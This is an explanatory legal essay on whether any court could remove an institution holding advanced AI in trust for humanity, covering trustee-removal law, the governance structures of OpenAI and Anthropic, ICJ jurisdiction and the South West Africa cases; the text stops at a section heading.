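# Could any court remove a trustee that controls advanced AI for all humanity?

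## What would a court need in order to remove a trustee for all humanity?

A trust is a legal relationship in which one person, the trustee, holds property or power for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. English courts developed the idea for family land and money, and lawyers have since extended it to charities, pension funds and even the government of territories. Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) extend it further. A state, company, non-profit body or international organisation would control the most capable systems and owe a duty to use them for all of humanity rather than for itself. Such a holder is an AI trustee, and its beneficiaries are everyone alive and, in some accounts, people not yet born.

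An owner may let a house rot, but a court can remove a trustee that does the same and give the house to a successor. Damages or an order to behave better would leave the trustee in charge. A trustee that had misused advanced AI once would then still have the means to do it again.

### How courts remove ordinary trustees

A trustee's central obligation is the duty of loyalty, which requires it to administer the trust solely in the beneficiaries' interests. Trusts and Powers' *Section 2.41 Self-Dealing* (2013), part of an American practitioners' handbook, lists eighteen specific prohibitions under this duty, and breaking one of them can be grounds for removal.

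English judges can remove a trustee under section 41 of the Trustee Act 1925 or under the court's "inherent jurisdiction", a power they hold without any statute because supervising trusts is their job. *In praise of Schumacher* (Kuhn, 2026) reports that the position is much the same in the main offshore trust centres. The leading case in all these places is still *Letterstedt v Broers*, which the Privy Council, the London court for colonial appeals, decided in 1884.

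Jacob Letterstedt, a Swedish-born brewer in Cape Town, died in 1862 and left most of his estate in trust for his only daughter and any children she might have. He named three executors, who were to decide by majority, and wanted paid inspectors to check the books twice a year. By 1866 two of the executors were dead. The survivor, a trust company called the Board of Executors, ran one branch of the business through its own directors and chose only inspectors connected with itself. It also overcharged the estate. In 1874 it agreed to refund £21,000, but it then entered further commissions that were disallowed when the accounts were next examined.

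The daughter accused the Board of fraud and sued to have it removed, but the Cape court refused. On appeal, the Privy Council found the fraud unproven but still told the Cape court to remove the Board, appoint proper persons in its place and transfer the trust property to them. The judges reasoned that a court's principal duty is to see that the trust is carried out properly, so a trustee may have to be removed even if the charges against it fail. They declined to lay down any rule beyond the broad principle that "their main guide must be the welfare of the beneficiaries". Hostility between trustee and beneficiary was not enough by itself to justify removal, but here it had grown out of the overcharging.

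This test would help a claimant against an AI trustee because it doesn't require proof of bad faith. The facts are also suggestive, since the brewer had designed checks on his trustee that lapsed while the trustee remained in place. But the test depends almost entirely on the judges' view of what is good for the beneficiaries, which is far easier to form about one heiress than about eight billion people who disagree.

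American law is more specific. The Uniform Trust Code is a model statute that states adopt with their own changes, and in the edition annotated by the Kansas Judicial Council, section 706 lets a beneficiary, a co-trustee or the settlor (the person who set up the trust) ask for removal. A court may also act on its own initiative. It can remove a trustee on any of four grounds:

- a serious breach of trust;
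- a lack of cooperation among co-trustees that substantially impairs the trust's administration;
- unfitness, unwillingness or persistent failure to run the trust effectively, if removal best serves the beneficiaries;
- a substantial change of circumstances, or a request from all the "qualified" beneficiaries, if removal best serves all the beneficiaries, does not defeat a material purpose of the trust, and a suitable successor is available.

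The court can make interim orders to protect the property while the case runs. According to the official comment to the code, a serious breach can be one act that does significant harm or a series of smaller lapses that would not justify removal individually. Nonprofit Issues' *Multiple Breaches of Trust Can Constitute "Significant Breach" to Remove Trustee* reports a case in which a court applied this comment to a charity's trustee.

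Whoever writes the terms of a trust can change every rule in the code's article on trustees, including those on removal, except the court's power to demand a bond, although judges keep a reserve power to act in the interests of justice. Someone who wanted to make an AI trustee impossible to remove would start with those terms. The terms can also make removal easier. In the ACTEC Foundation's *Removal of Trustees*, the Oklahoma lawyer Jim Milton distinguishes removal by a court for cause from two routes that don't need a judge. The trust document may let someone dismiss the trustee, and some statutes let the settlor and all the beneficiaries agree to do so.

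Even so, judges are wary of removing trustees. Kansas courts treat removal as a drastic step for when the estate is in actual danger, and Kuhn wants English courts to hold fewer full-scale trials over removal.

### Six requirements

A court that removes a trustee relies on six things, whether or not anyone in the courtroom mentions them:

1. Jurisdiction: legal power to decide this dispute with this trustee in it.
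2. A claimant with standing, that is, somebody with the right to bring the claim, usually because of a legal interest or injury of their own.
3. A rule to apply, which means both a duty that the trustee owes and a test for when a breach or failure justifies removal.
4. Power to remove the trustee and put a successor in its place.
5. Impartial judges.
6. Obedience, from the trustee or from the people who can carry out the transfer without it.

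Suppose a grandmother in Salt Lake City leaves a house and some savings to her brother in trust for her two grown grandchildren, and he rents the house to himself at half the market rate. A Utah court has jurisdiction because he and the house are in Utah. Under the Utah Code's *Removal of trustee*, the state's version of section 706 since May 2025, a qualified beneficiary may ask for removal, so the grandchildren have standing. The lease breaches the brother's duty of loyalty. The same section gives the judge power to remove him, and the code sets an order of priority for choosing his successor. The judge has never met the family and has no stake in the rent. After the order, the bank changes the name on the account, the county changes the name on the title, and a sheriff removes the brother from the house if he will not leave. The parties argue only about the rent, and the other five of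 the six requirements are met without dispute.

The settlor's personal representative and everyone with an interest in a 1904 family settlement brought the claim that reached the High Court of Australia as *Miller v. Cameron* (1936). A Tasmanian judge had ordered the removal of the trustee, a solicitor, and the state's appeal court had upheld the order.

Humanity cannot do that, and the other requirements are not automatically met at that scale either. The trustee may be a government that a foreign judge cannot simply summon. The judge is one of the beneficiaries, and is probably also a citizen of some country with a stake in who holds the technology. Transferring the property is also harder than with a house, because the old trustee could hand over the files that make up an AI model and still keep a copy.

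### Four kinds of trustee

How hard each requirement is to meet depends on who the trustee is. A state could hold advanced AI through its government; the closest precedent is South Africa's League of Nations mandate over South West Africa, which required it to govern the territory for the inhabitants' good. A company could hold the technology it has built, under a duty written into its charter. A non-profit or a trust could control such a company. Governments could also create an international organisation by treaty and give it control of the AI. National courts routinely hear cases involving companies and charities, but are much more reluctant to hear cases involving foreign states and international organisations.

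No trustee for all humanity exists today, and no court has ever had to decide whether to remove one. The closest arrangements are at two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, where a body with a mission to benefit humanity has power over a business with investors.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the interests of stockholders and of other people affected by the company's conduct.

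The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), give more detail in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, drawing on the company's charter and the conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California set for the restructuring. The Foundation owns 26% of the company. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not profit, and a committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Investors with two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation picks the replacements. The *November update* from the campaign Not For Private Gain also found that only the Foundation can hire directors, and suggested that how it uses these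 powers might matter more than how they are worded.

So a body devoted to humanity can already dismiss the people who run a leading AI company. But the directors of that body, the OpenAI Foundation, choose their own successors, and nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. In 2026, the Foundation announced that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. If the company betrayed the mission, the Foundation's directors would mostly have to dismiss themselves. They also have little separate management to prompt them to act. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that by the middle of the year the Foundation had still not named an executive director. The attorneys general did insist that one Foundation director, the chair of the safety committee, not sit on the company's board.

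Those two officials are also the main outside check. They can apparently intervene if the Foundation keeps directors who act against the mission, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the means or the political weight to do so. Both scholars are unsure who else could sue. Under Delaware's statute, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so people have no claim against OpenAI's directors merely because its mission is to benefit humanity. Elon Musk, a co-founder, has tried another way to get into court in *Musk v. Altman*. Of the six requirements, OpenAI's arrangement has courts with jurisdiction and a stated duty, but the only clear claimants are the two officials, who answer to the voters of two American states.

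### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of its shares and elects four of its seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms, have no financial stake in Anthropic, and choose new trustees after consulting the company.

In October 2023, the trust's designers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which serves a purpose instead of particular beneficiaries. The purpose combines profit, the interests of people whom the company affects, and the development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trust therefore has no legal beneficiaries whose welfare could guide a court in the way the Privy Council had in mind. The only parties listed as able to enforce it are the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its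 shares for long enough. A Delaware trust institution serves as an extra trustee with narrow powers so that the state's courts and law apply.

Stockholders can also remove the trustees without going to court. A large enough majority can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this provision a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. The required majority rises over time, and Anthropic has not published it. The company's seven co-founders, who seem to own a little under 2% each, may be able to block such a vote, depending on the threshold.

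A court that wanted to replace such trustees might find few candidates. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter call the people in charge of such missions "self-appointed mission guardians" and describe them as "agents without principals". The usual complaint is that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and nobody can write an incentive contract for benefiting society. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much and harm both investors and their own mission. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the only firm they know of with such guardians is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

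When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract, but Unilever eventually gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. In late 2025 a new parent company removed the chair and two other directors without going to court, by rewriting the bylaws to impose a retroactive nine-year term limit. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The ousted directors then asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

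On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which was supposed to act as a guardian, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently at least partly over safety. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit arm, offered him a job, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to follow him. Five days later he was chief executive again, and all but one of the directors who had held out against his return were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him and a mission to justify it, but the people whose cooperation it needed refused to give it.

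Three firms are thin evidence for a general law about guardians, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter also concede that OpenAI's directors may have had motives other than safety, which would make the episode weaker evidence that guardians defeat their own mission. Their point about accountability survives these doubts, but the remedy they favour, Anthropic's kill switch, makes guardians answerable to investors, who are not the beneficiaries. Fried and Reiter expect that stockholders would leave the trustees alone if humanity were truly at risk, but this is an untested guess about how people with a lot of money at stake would behave. They also predict that few firms will copy the fully insulated model. If they are right, the next company that promises to hold AI for everyone will probably let shareholders remove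 its guardians.

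## Can the International Court of Justice hear a case against a state that has not agreed to be sued?

No, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if all the parties have consented, and only states may be parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025). The ICJ, in The Hague, is the United Nations' principal court. Its fifteen judges settle legal disputes between states, and no one can appeal against their judgments. Belonging to the United Nations lets a country use the Court, but it does not let other countries sue that country there without its consent.

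This matters if the AI trustee is a government, or a company that its home state (where it is incorporated or headquartered) chooses to protect.

### Four ways to consent

Most of the rules are in Article 36 of the Court's Statute, its founding treaty. Two states that already have a dispute can sign a special agreement to put it before the judges, as the United States and Canada did in 1979 over their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine. Both governments have to prefer the risk of losing to leaving the dispute unresolved.

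States can also consent in advance by joining a treaty with a jurisdiction clause, which sends disputes about that treaty to a named court. Over 300 treaties give the ICJ jurisdiction, according to Reuters' *What is the International Court of Justice?* (2026). This consent covers only disputes about the treaty itself. Under a clause in a treaty on consular relations, for example, the judges can rule on a prisoner's right to see his consul, but not on whether his trial was fair in other respects.

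The broadest form of consent is an optional-clause declaration under Article 36(2). A state that makes this declaration accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has also made one. The disputes can concern the meaning of a treaty, any question of international law, facts that would amount to a breach of an international obligation, or the reparation due for that breach.

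Finally, a claimant can file a case before the accused state has agreed to be sued. The Court sends the claim to that state and takes no further step unless it agrees to be sued in that case. France agreed to be sued by the Republic of the Congo in 2003 and by Djibouti in 2006. The Court ruled against France on one point of Djibouti's claim.

### What 75 declarations are worth

Iceland deposited an optional-clause declaration on 26 February 2026. *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reported that this brought the total to 75, and Reuters gave the same figure on 19 November. That total is less than two-fifths of the UN's 193 members.

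Most of the countries that matter most for advanced AI do not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The United Nations' *Declarations recognizing as compulsory the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, in an edition from before Iceland's declaration, lists the United States in brackets, which mark a declaration that has ended. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the mid-1980s, while Nicaragua was suing it. China is not listed. The government in Beijing told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the declaration its predecessor had made in 1946. France's declaration has ended and Russia has none, so the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts compulsory jurisdiction. In *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*, a statement to the UN General Assembly, the UK's legal adviser, Sally Langrish, cited that acceptance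 as evidence of British support for the Court.

Even 75 overstates how much consent there is, because states attach reservations, which are exceptions to what they accept. Under the principle of reciprocity, the Court has jurisdiction only where the two states' declarations overlap, so the state that is sued can rely on the claimant's exceptions as well as its own. In 1957, for example, the Court dismissed France's case against Norway over loans owed to French bondholders. France's declaration excluded matters that France itself considered domestic, and Norway relied on that exception even though its own declaration had none like it. A state that planned to sue over an AI trustee should therefore keep its own declaration as free of exceptions as possible.

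The table compares six declarations, using texts from the UN and from *Statute of the International Court of Justice* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

| State and year | Main limits | Effect on a claim about an AI trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 2026 | Special limits on law-of-the-sea disputes only | Open |
| Iran, 2023 | Accepts only disputes about the immunity of states and their property | Closed |
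| Romania, 2015 | No disputes connected with armed conflict, self-defence or troops abroad | Closed if the dispute concerns AI used in war |
| Poland, 2024 | No domestic matters; six months' notice of a claim | Open if an international duty is at stake |
| Canada, 2023 | No domestic matters; no claims by Commonwealth members; six months' notice | Open to some states, but Canada can close it at once |
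| United Kingdom, 2017 | No claims by present or former Commonwealth members; six months' notice | Open to some states, but Britain can close it at once |

The effect of a notice requirement depends on how quickly a state can change its declaration. A claimant must give Canada six months' notice before filing, and Canada can change its declaration with immediate effect, so it can exclude the dispute during the wait. The British declaration contains the same two provisions. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, describes the Canadian declaration as an "effective withdrawal" from the system. Poland's changes take effect after six months, so a claimant that gave notice and filed as soon as it could would have a fair chance of filing before Poland could exclude the dispute.

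A claimant has to file before the other state withdraws its consent, because a later withdrawal does not end the case. The Court settled this in 1953, in a case where Guatemala's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction had expired a few weeks after Liechtenstein sued.

The nearest real example of a small state suing over a technology that endangers everybody is from 2014, when the Marshall Islands filed claims against nine states with nuclear weapons for failing to negotiate disarmament. One was the United States, which had tested 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands. Six of the nine had no optional-clause declaration, so the Marshall Islands invited them to consent to the case, and none did. The cases against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom went ahead until 2016, when the Court dismissed them because it found no legal dispute had existed before the Marshall Islands filed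 its claims. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

In February 2017 the United Kingdom replaced its declaration. The new text added the notice period and an exception for disputes about nuclear weapons, unless the other nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and join the case. A British government could write a similar exception for advanced AI.

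### Sudan v. United Arab Emirates

Sudan's government has been fighting a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. On 5 March 2025, Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under the 1948 Genocide Convention. Sudan alleged that the paramilitaries had systematically murdered men and boys of the Masalit people in West Darfur and raped women and girls, and that the UAE was supporting the paramilitaries. The UAE denies supporting them. Sudan also asked for provisional measures, which are interim orders to protect rights until the Court gives judgment.

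The case depended entirely on Article IX of the Convention, a jurisdiction clause that lets any party to a dispute about the treaty take the dispute to the ICJ. Both states had joined the Convention, but the UAE had entered a reservation to Article IX when it joined in 2005, and neither Sudan nor any other state had objected.

The UAE worded that reservation clumsily. It declared that it "makes a reservation with respect to article 9" and then repeated most of the article without saying what the reservation did. Sudan's lawyers based two arguments on this wording, and the judges answered both in the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2025).

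Sudan argued that the UAE's reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention was too vague to exclude the Court's jurisdiction. It said the UAE might have wanted only some preconditions, or a further chance to consent. The reservation also left out a phrase in Article IX about disputes over a state's own responsibility for genocide, so perhaps the UAE had meant to let the Court hear those. The Court disagreed. The omitted phrase begins with "including", so the broader words before it, which the UAE had repeated, already cover such disputes.

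As a fallback, Sudan argued that the reservation was invalid because it was incompatible with the treaty's purpose of protecting the existence of whole peoples. The Court replied that the reservation excluded one method of settling disputes and did not affect the duty not to commit genocide. It had accepted such reservations before, including in 1999, when one blocked Yugoslavia's claim against the United States.

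To order provisional measures, the Court only has to find that it appears to have jurisdiction. Sudan's case failed even that test, so on 5 May 2025 the judges refused the measures by 14 votes to 2. They also voted 9 to 7 to remove the case from the Court's list, two months after Sudan had filed it.

The judges wrote that they were "deeply concerned about the unfolding human tragedy in Sudan", but they held that the Court's Statute barred them from taking any position on the merits of the allegations. They distinguished whether a state has accepted the Court's jurisdiction from whether it is obeying the law. The UAE must still comply with the Genocide Convention and is still responsible for any breach.

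The Court had reasoned in the same way in 2006, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda. It held that even the prohibition of genocide, from which no state may exempt itself, does not create jurisdiction. The gravity of an alleged breach therefore does not affect whether the Court can hear a case. Even a claim that a government had used advanced AI to subjugate its neighbours would need that government's consent.

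Critics have attacked the order on two grounds, the narrower of which concerns the vote to end the case. Five of the judges who refused the interim orders still voted to keep the case on the Court's list. That would have let Sudan argue about jurisdiction in full written pleadings, not just in one day of hearings. The majority answered that there was no point in keeping a case the Court would certainly never decide.

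The broader objection is to the reservation itself. In a joint opinion in the Congo's case against Rwanda, five judges wrote that it was not self-evident that a reservation to Article IX was compatible with the Convention, and that the Court should revisit the matter. One of them was Bruno Simma, whom Sudan chose to sit as its judge in 2025, and he voted against both parts of the order. The objection has force, because a government that organises a genocide is unlikely to prosecute itself, and another state's claim at the ICJ may be the only way to get its conduct before a judge. But to accept the objection, the Court would have had to overturn several of its own decisions, and states that had joined the Convention relying on their reservations would have had reason to leave. On the law as it stood, the majority was probably right about jurisdiction. The vote to strike the case out was harder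 to justify, although a longer case would very likely have ended the same way.

The UAE still held its position in November 2026, when it told the United Nations that the Court's jurisdiction in disputes between states depends on their consent, as Al Bayan reported in *الإمارات*. It also urged states to obey the Court's binding decisions.

The same treaty, the Genocide Convention, let Gambia sue Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, because Myanmar had joined without a reservation to Article IX. According to Reuters, the Court ruled on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide. If states write a treaty for an AI trustee, they could avoid the problem Sudan faced by including a jurisdiction clause and forbidding reservations to it, though a state that disliked the clause could still refuse to join.

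### When the real wrongdoer is absent

A claimant that cannot sue a powerful state may instead try to sue another state that helped that state and has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Monetary Gold rule often blocks such a case, because the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not a party.

The rule takes its name from gold that German forces removed from Rome in 1943. The gold belonged to Albania. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were responsible for returning it after the war. Britain wanted it because Albania owed it damages under an earlier ICJ judgment, and Italy wanted it because Albania had nationalised a bank with Italian shareholders. Italy sued the three powers, which had all agreed to the procedure, but Albania did not take part. The Court held in 1954 that it could not decide Italy's claim without first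 deciding whether Albania had wronged Italy. Because Albania's rights were the subject of the case, the judges declined to rule on the claim.

Forty-one years later the Court applied the rule to reject a claim on behalf of a people. Portugal was the administering power of East Timor, a colony that Indonesia had invaded in 1975. The UN Charter describes the administration of such territories as a "sacred trust", so Portugal was in effect a trustee that had lost possession. In 1989 Australia made a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil under the sea between Australia and East Timor. Portugal could not sue Indonesia, which had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so it sued Australia, which had accepted it.

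In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal argued that Australia itself had acted wrongly by negotiating with Indonesia, because doing so ignored both Portugal's status and the East Timorese people's right to decide their own future. The Court accepted that the duty to respect this right is owed to all, so any state may complain of a breach. But it held, by 14 votes to 2, that it could not decide whether Australia had been wrong to deal with Indonesia without deciding whether Indonesia had been entitled to make the treaty. It needed Indonesia's consent to decide that, despite the importance of the right.

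The rule does not bar every case that might affect a state outside the proceedings. In 1992 the Court let Nauru, a Pacific island, sue Australia over damage from phosphate mining during the years when Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly governed it under a UN trusteeship. A ruling on Australia's share of responsibility might affect the other two governments, but the Court did not have to judge their conduct first. If several states jointly controlled advanced AI, a claimant might therefore be able to sue only one of them.

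Nicaragua's current case against Germany may clarify how far the rule reaches. Nicaragua accuses Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel, which is not a party to the case. In 2024 Germany argued that the judges could not assess its conduct without first assessing Israel's. In September 2026 it again asked the Court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

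### Iceland sues the United States

Suppose a company in California controls the world's most capable AI and has promised in its charter to use it for all humanity. It starts selling its best systems only to its own investors' businesses. The United States government could intervene but leaves the directors in place. Iceland, which has fewer than half a million people and has accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction with almost no restrictions, asks the court to order the United States to have the directors replaced.

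The United States would have to sign a special agreement to bring the case before the Court. It signed one with Canada over the Gulf of Maine because it wanted to settle the maritime boundary, but it has no comparable reason to put one of its leading companies at risk.

Iceland would next look for a treaty, and the obvious candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which Iceland, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed on the day it opened in September 2024. (The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.) Under the convention's article on disputes, the parties must negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, including the regular conference of the convention's members. The article does not require them to go to the ICJ or any other court. The United States would also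 not be bound by the convention if it had only signed and not ratified it. The convention does not make anybody a trustee, since it deals with whether AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, two other well-known international texts on AI, are political commitments with no jurisdiction clause.

Older treaties on other subjects are unlikely to give the Court jurisdiction. The United States is a party to the Genocide Convention, but its reservation to Article IX requires its specific consent before anyone can bring it before the ICJ under that article. China also has a reservation to Article IX. Some American commercial treaties send disputes to the Court, but they protect trade and investment between two countries, so they are a poor basis for enforcing a duty to humanity. The United States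 has also shown that it will leave treaties that expose it to claims. In 2005 it withdrew from the protocol that let the ICJ hear consular disputes, after losing a case about Mexicans on death row. In 2018 it announced that it would end its friendship treaty with Iran, after Iran had sued under that treaty.

Iceland's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction doesn't help, because the United States has none. If Iceland files anyway and asks for consent afterwards, the Court sends the application to the United States and takes no further action unless the United States consents, as happened when the Marshall Islands tried this. China could block a claim in the same ways.

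The United Kingdom would be easier to sue. Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. Britain does not accept claims from states whose own declarations are less than twelve months old, so Iceland could not file before 26 February 2027. Iceland would also have to give six months' notice, which would give Britain enough time to change its declaration. Tuvalu and Barbados could not sue Britain this way because both belong to the Commonwealth.

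If Iceland got its case against Britain past these obstacles, it would still have to identify a duty that Britain owed it under international law. A promise in a company's charter binds the company under the law where it is incorporated. Another state has a claim over that promise only if a treaty or a rule of customary law makes the company's home state responsible for it, and no existing AI treaty makes a state responsible for a trustee's promises.

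Iceland might instead sue the Netherlands, which has accepted the Court's jurisdiction and is where the company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If Iceland complained that the Dutch were helping the United States breach its duties, the Monetary Gold rule would stop the case, because the judges would first have to decide whether the United States had breached them. Iceland could avoid the rule by relying on a duty that the Netherlands had breached on its own, such as a treaty promise not to supply a trustee that betrays its trust. But the judgment would bind only Iceland and the Netherlands. The Court might order the Dutch government to stop the exports, but the trustee's directors in California would remain in office and keep the chips they already had.

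## Has the International Court of Justice ever dealt with the removal of a trustee?

Yes, the ICJ has dealt with the removal of South Africa as trustee of South West Africa, now Namibia. The UN General Assembly, not the Court, removed South Africa in October 1966, three months after the Court had dismissed a case against South Africa without deciding whether the country had done anything wrong. In 1971 the Court advised that the removal was valid. South Africa stayed until Namibia became independent in 1990.

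### How South Africa became a trustee

South West Africa was a German colony until the First World War. South Africa wanted to annex it, and some of the Allies had secretly agreed during the war to recognise such claims, according to *The South West Africa Cases*, a note in the Washington University Law Quarterly. US President Woodrow Wilson opposed annexation, and the outcome was the mandate system of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Under this system, selected states would govern former colonies such as South West Africa on the League's behalf. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, described the well-being and development of the peoples in these territories as "a sacred trust of civilisation".

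The League's Council confirmed South Africa's mandate in December 1920. South Africa could apply its own laws in the territory as if it were part of South Africa, but it had to "promote to the utmost" the well-being and social progress of the inhabitants. It had to report to the Council every year, and a commission of independent experts examined the reports. South Africa also accepted a jurisdiction clause, under which "any dispute whatever" with another League member about the mandate would go to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, if negotiation failed.

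When the League of Nations dissolved itself in 1946, every mandated territory except South West Africa became independent or moved into the UN's new trusteeship system. South Africa, which held the mandate for South West Africa, asked the General Assembly to approve annexation, and the Assembly refused. In 1949 South Africa stopped sending reports on the territory. In 1950 the ICJ advised that the mandate still bound South Africa, that the UN had taken over the League's supervision, and that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone. South Africa first responded that the opinion was only advisory.

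### Ethiopia and Liberia sue

On 4 November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia each filed a claim against South Africa. Both had belonged to the League, so they could rely on the jurisdiction clause, and the ICJ's Statute transfers to it the disputes that older treaties sent to its predecessor. Their main complaint was apartheid, South Africa's system of racial separation. *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Louis Mbanefo* (1966) lists some of the laws, and neither side disputed them. Only white people could vote for the territory's legislature. A black worker who left his employer without permission could go to prison, and on release he had to return to the same employer unless someone had cancelled his contract.

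The two states asked the Court to declare that the mandate was still in force, and that South Africa had to end apartheid, resume its reports and close its military bases in the territory. They did not ask it to remove South Africa, so South Africa would have stayed in charge even if they had won on every point.

In 1962 the Court accepted jurisdiction by eight votes to seven. A staff study in the International Commission of Jurists' pamphlet *South West Africa* summarises the majority's reasons. The League's Council could decide only by unanimity, and South Africa could vote on its own mandate. Neither the League nor the Council could sue. A claim by a member state was therefore the inhabitants' last protection, and the majority read the jurisdiction clause as giving every member a legal interest in bringing one.

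The case then went to a full hearing. The judges sat for about 100 days and heard fourteen witnesses and experts, all of whom South Africa had called.

### Why the claim failed in 1966

On 18 July 1966 the Court rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's claim without deciding whether apartheid broke the mandate, or even whether the mandate still existed. The reasoning in *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* (1966) depends on a distinction between two kinds of provision. "Conduct" provisions set out how South Africa had to govern and what it owed to the inhabitants. "Special interests" provisions gave other League members rights of their own, such as the right of their missionaries to enter the territory and live there. Ethiopia and Liberia's complaint concerned only the conduct provisions.

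The judges then found that South Africa had owed its duties of conduct to the League itself. South Africa had accepted the mandate on the League's behalf and reported to the League's Council, and only the Council had to agree to any change in the terms. The other members were not parties to the mandate. They could raise complaints at League meetings, but in the Court's view no member had ever had a right of its own to demand that South Africa perform the trust. If each member had held that right, a governing state might have faced 40 or 50 separate supervisors with different opinions. Ethiopia and Liberia could not have gained the right merely because the League dissolved.

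The jurisdiction clause was an obvious difficulty because it covered "any dispute whatever" about the mandate's provisions. The Court answered that such a clause lets a state take an existing right to court but does not create the right. It compared the mandate with minority-protection treaties from the same years, such as the one with Poland, which expressly allowed any member of the League's Council to sue. The drafters therefore knew how to let one state sue for the sake of other people. The Court found further support in the UN's trusteeship agreements, which had a similar clause only when they also gave other states interests of their own.

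The Court said this also explained why it was not contradicting its 1962 decision, which had settled only whether the two states could use the clause. Whether they had a right to enforce was part of the merits.

Ethiopia and Liberia also argued that individual members had to be able to sue, because otherwise a state could break its mandate with impunity. The Council could not overrule a governing state, and an advisory opinion would not bind one. The Court replied that the system's founders had knowingly accepted that risk. It added that international law did not recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest, although the Court has since heard some claims that come close to one. The judges held that even if nobody could now enforce the mandate, the Court had to accept that, because inventing a right would be legislating.

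The judges divided seven to seven. The President, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, then used his casting vote to reject the claim.

The lists of votes in the *South West Africa* pamphlet show that the outcome depended heavily on which judges were sitting. Six of the seven judges who had opposed jurisdiction in 1962, including Spender, sat again in 1966, and all six voted to reject the claim. Only four of the eight who had accepted jurisdiction sat again, and all four dissented.

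### The dissenters' argument

Isaac Forster, a Senegalese judge who had joined the Court after 1962, wrote that the outcome "passes my understanding". His central point in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Forster* (Forster, 1966) is that the mandate existed for the inhabitants, who could not come to the Court themselves because they were not a state. Nor did they have the nationality of any state that could sue for them. If a state can sue only when it has a stake of its own, the inhabitants' case is never heard. Forster added that the Court had already accepted a different kind of interest in 1951, when it advised that the parties to the Genocide Convention have no individual interests in it, only a common interest in achieving its purposes.

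Mbanefo, the Nigerian judge whom Ethiopia and Liberia had chosen to sit in the case, wrote that on the majority's reading, South Africa could have blocked the Council with its vote, ignored the Council's opinions and even changed the mandate's terms, and no court could have stopped it. South Africa had promised to go to court over "any dispute whatever", but the only special-interests provision in this mandate was the article on missionaries, so on the majority's reading a court could rule against it only for mistreating missionaries. Mbanefo wrote that this put the mandate on the same legal level as the annexation it was meant to prevent.

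The majority's account of how the League was supposed to work was reasonable, and the comparison with the minorities treaties is good evidence for it. But it relied on the Council to protect the inhabitants, even though the majority accepted that the Council could not impose its will and had ceased to exist twenty years earlier. The dissenters had the stronger argument, staying closer to the words of the clause and to what the Court had said about them in 1962.

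States can avoid this result for an AI trustee by careful drafting. Suppose a treaty promises every member access to the trustee's systems and also requires the trustee to act for all humanity. If the jurisdiction clause mentions only "disputes", a court that followed the 1966 judgment might hear a state's complaint about its own access but refuse to hear its complaint about anyone else's. The drafters could instead follow the minorities treaties and state that a member may sue over the trustee's treatment of the beneficiaries even if the member has lost nothing.

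### The General Assembly removes the trustee

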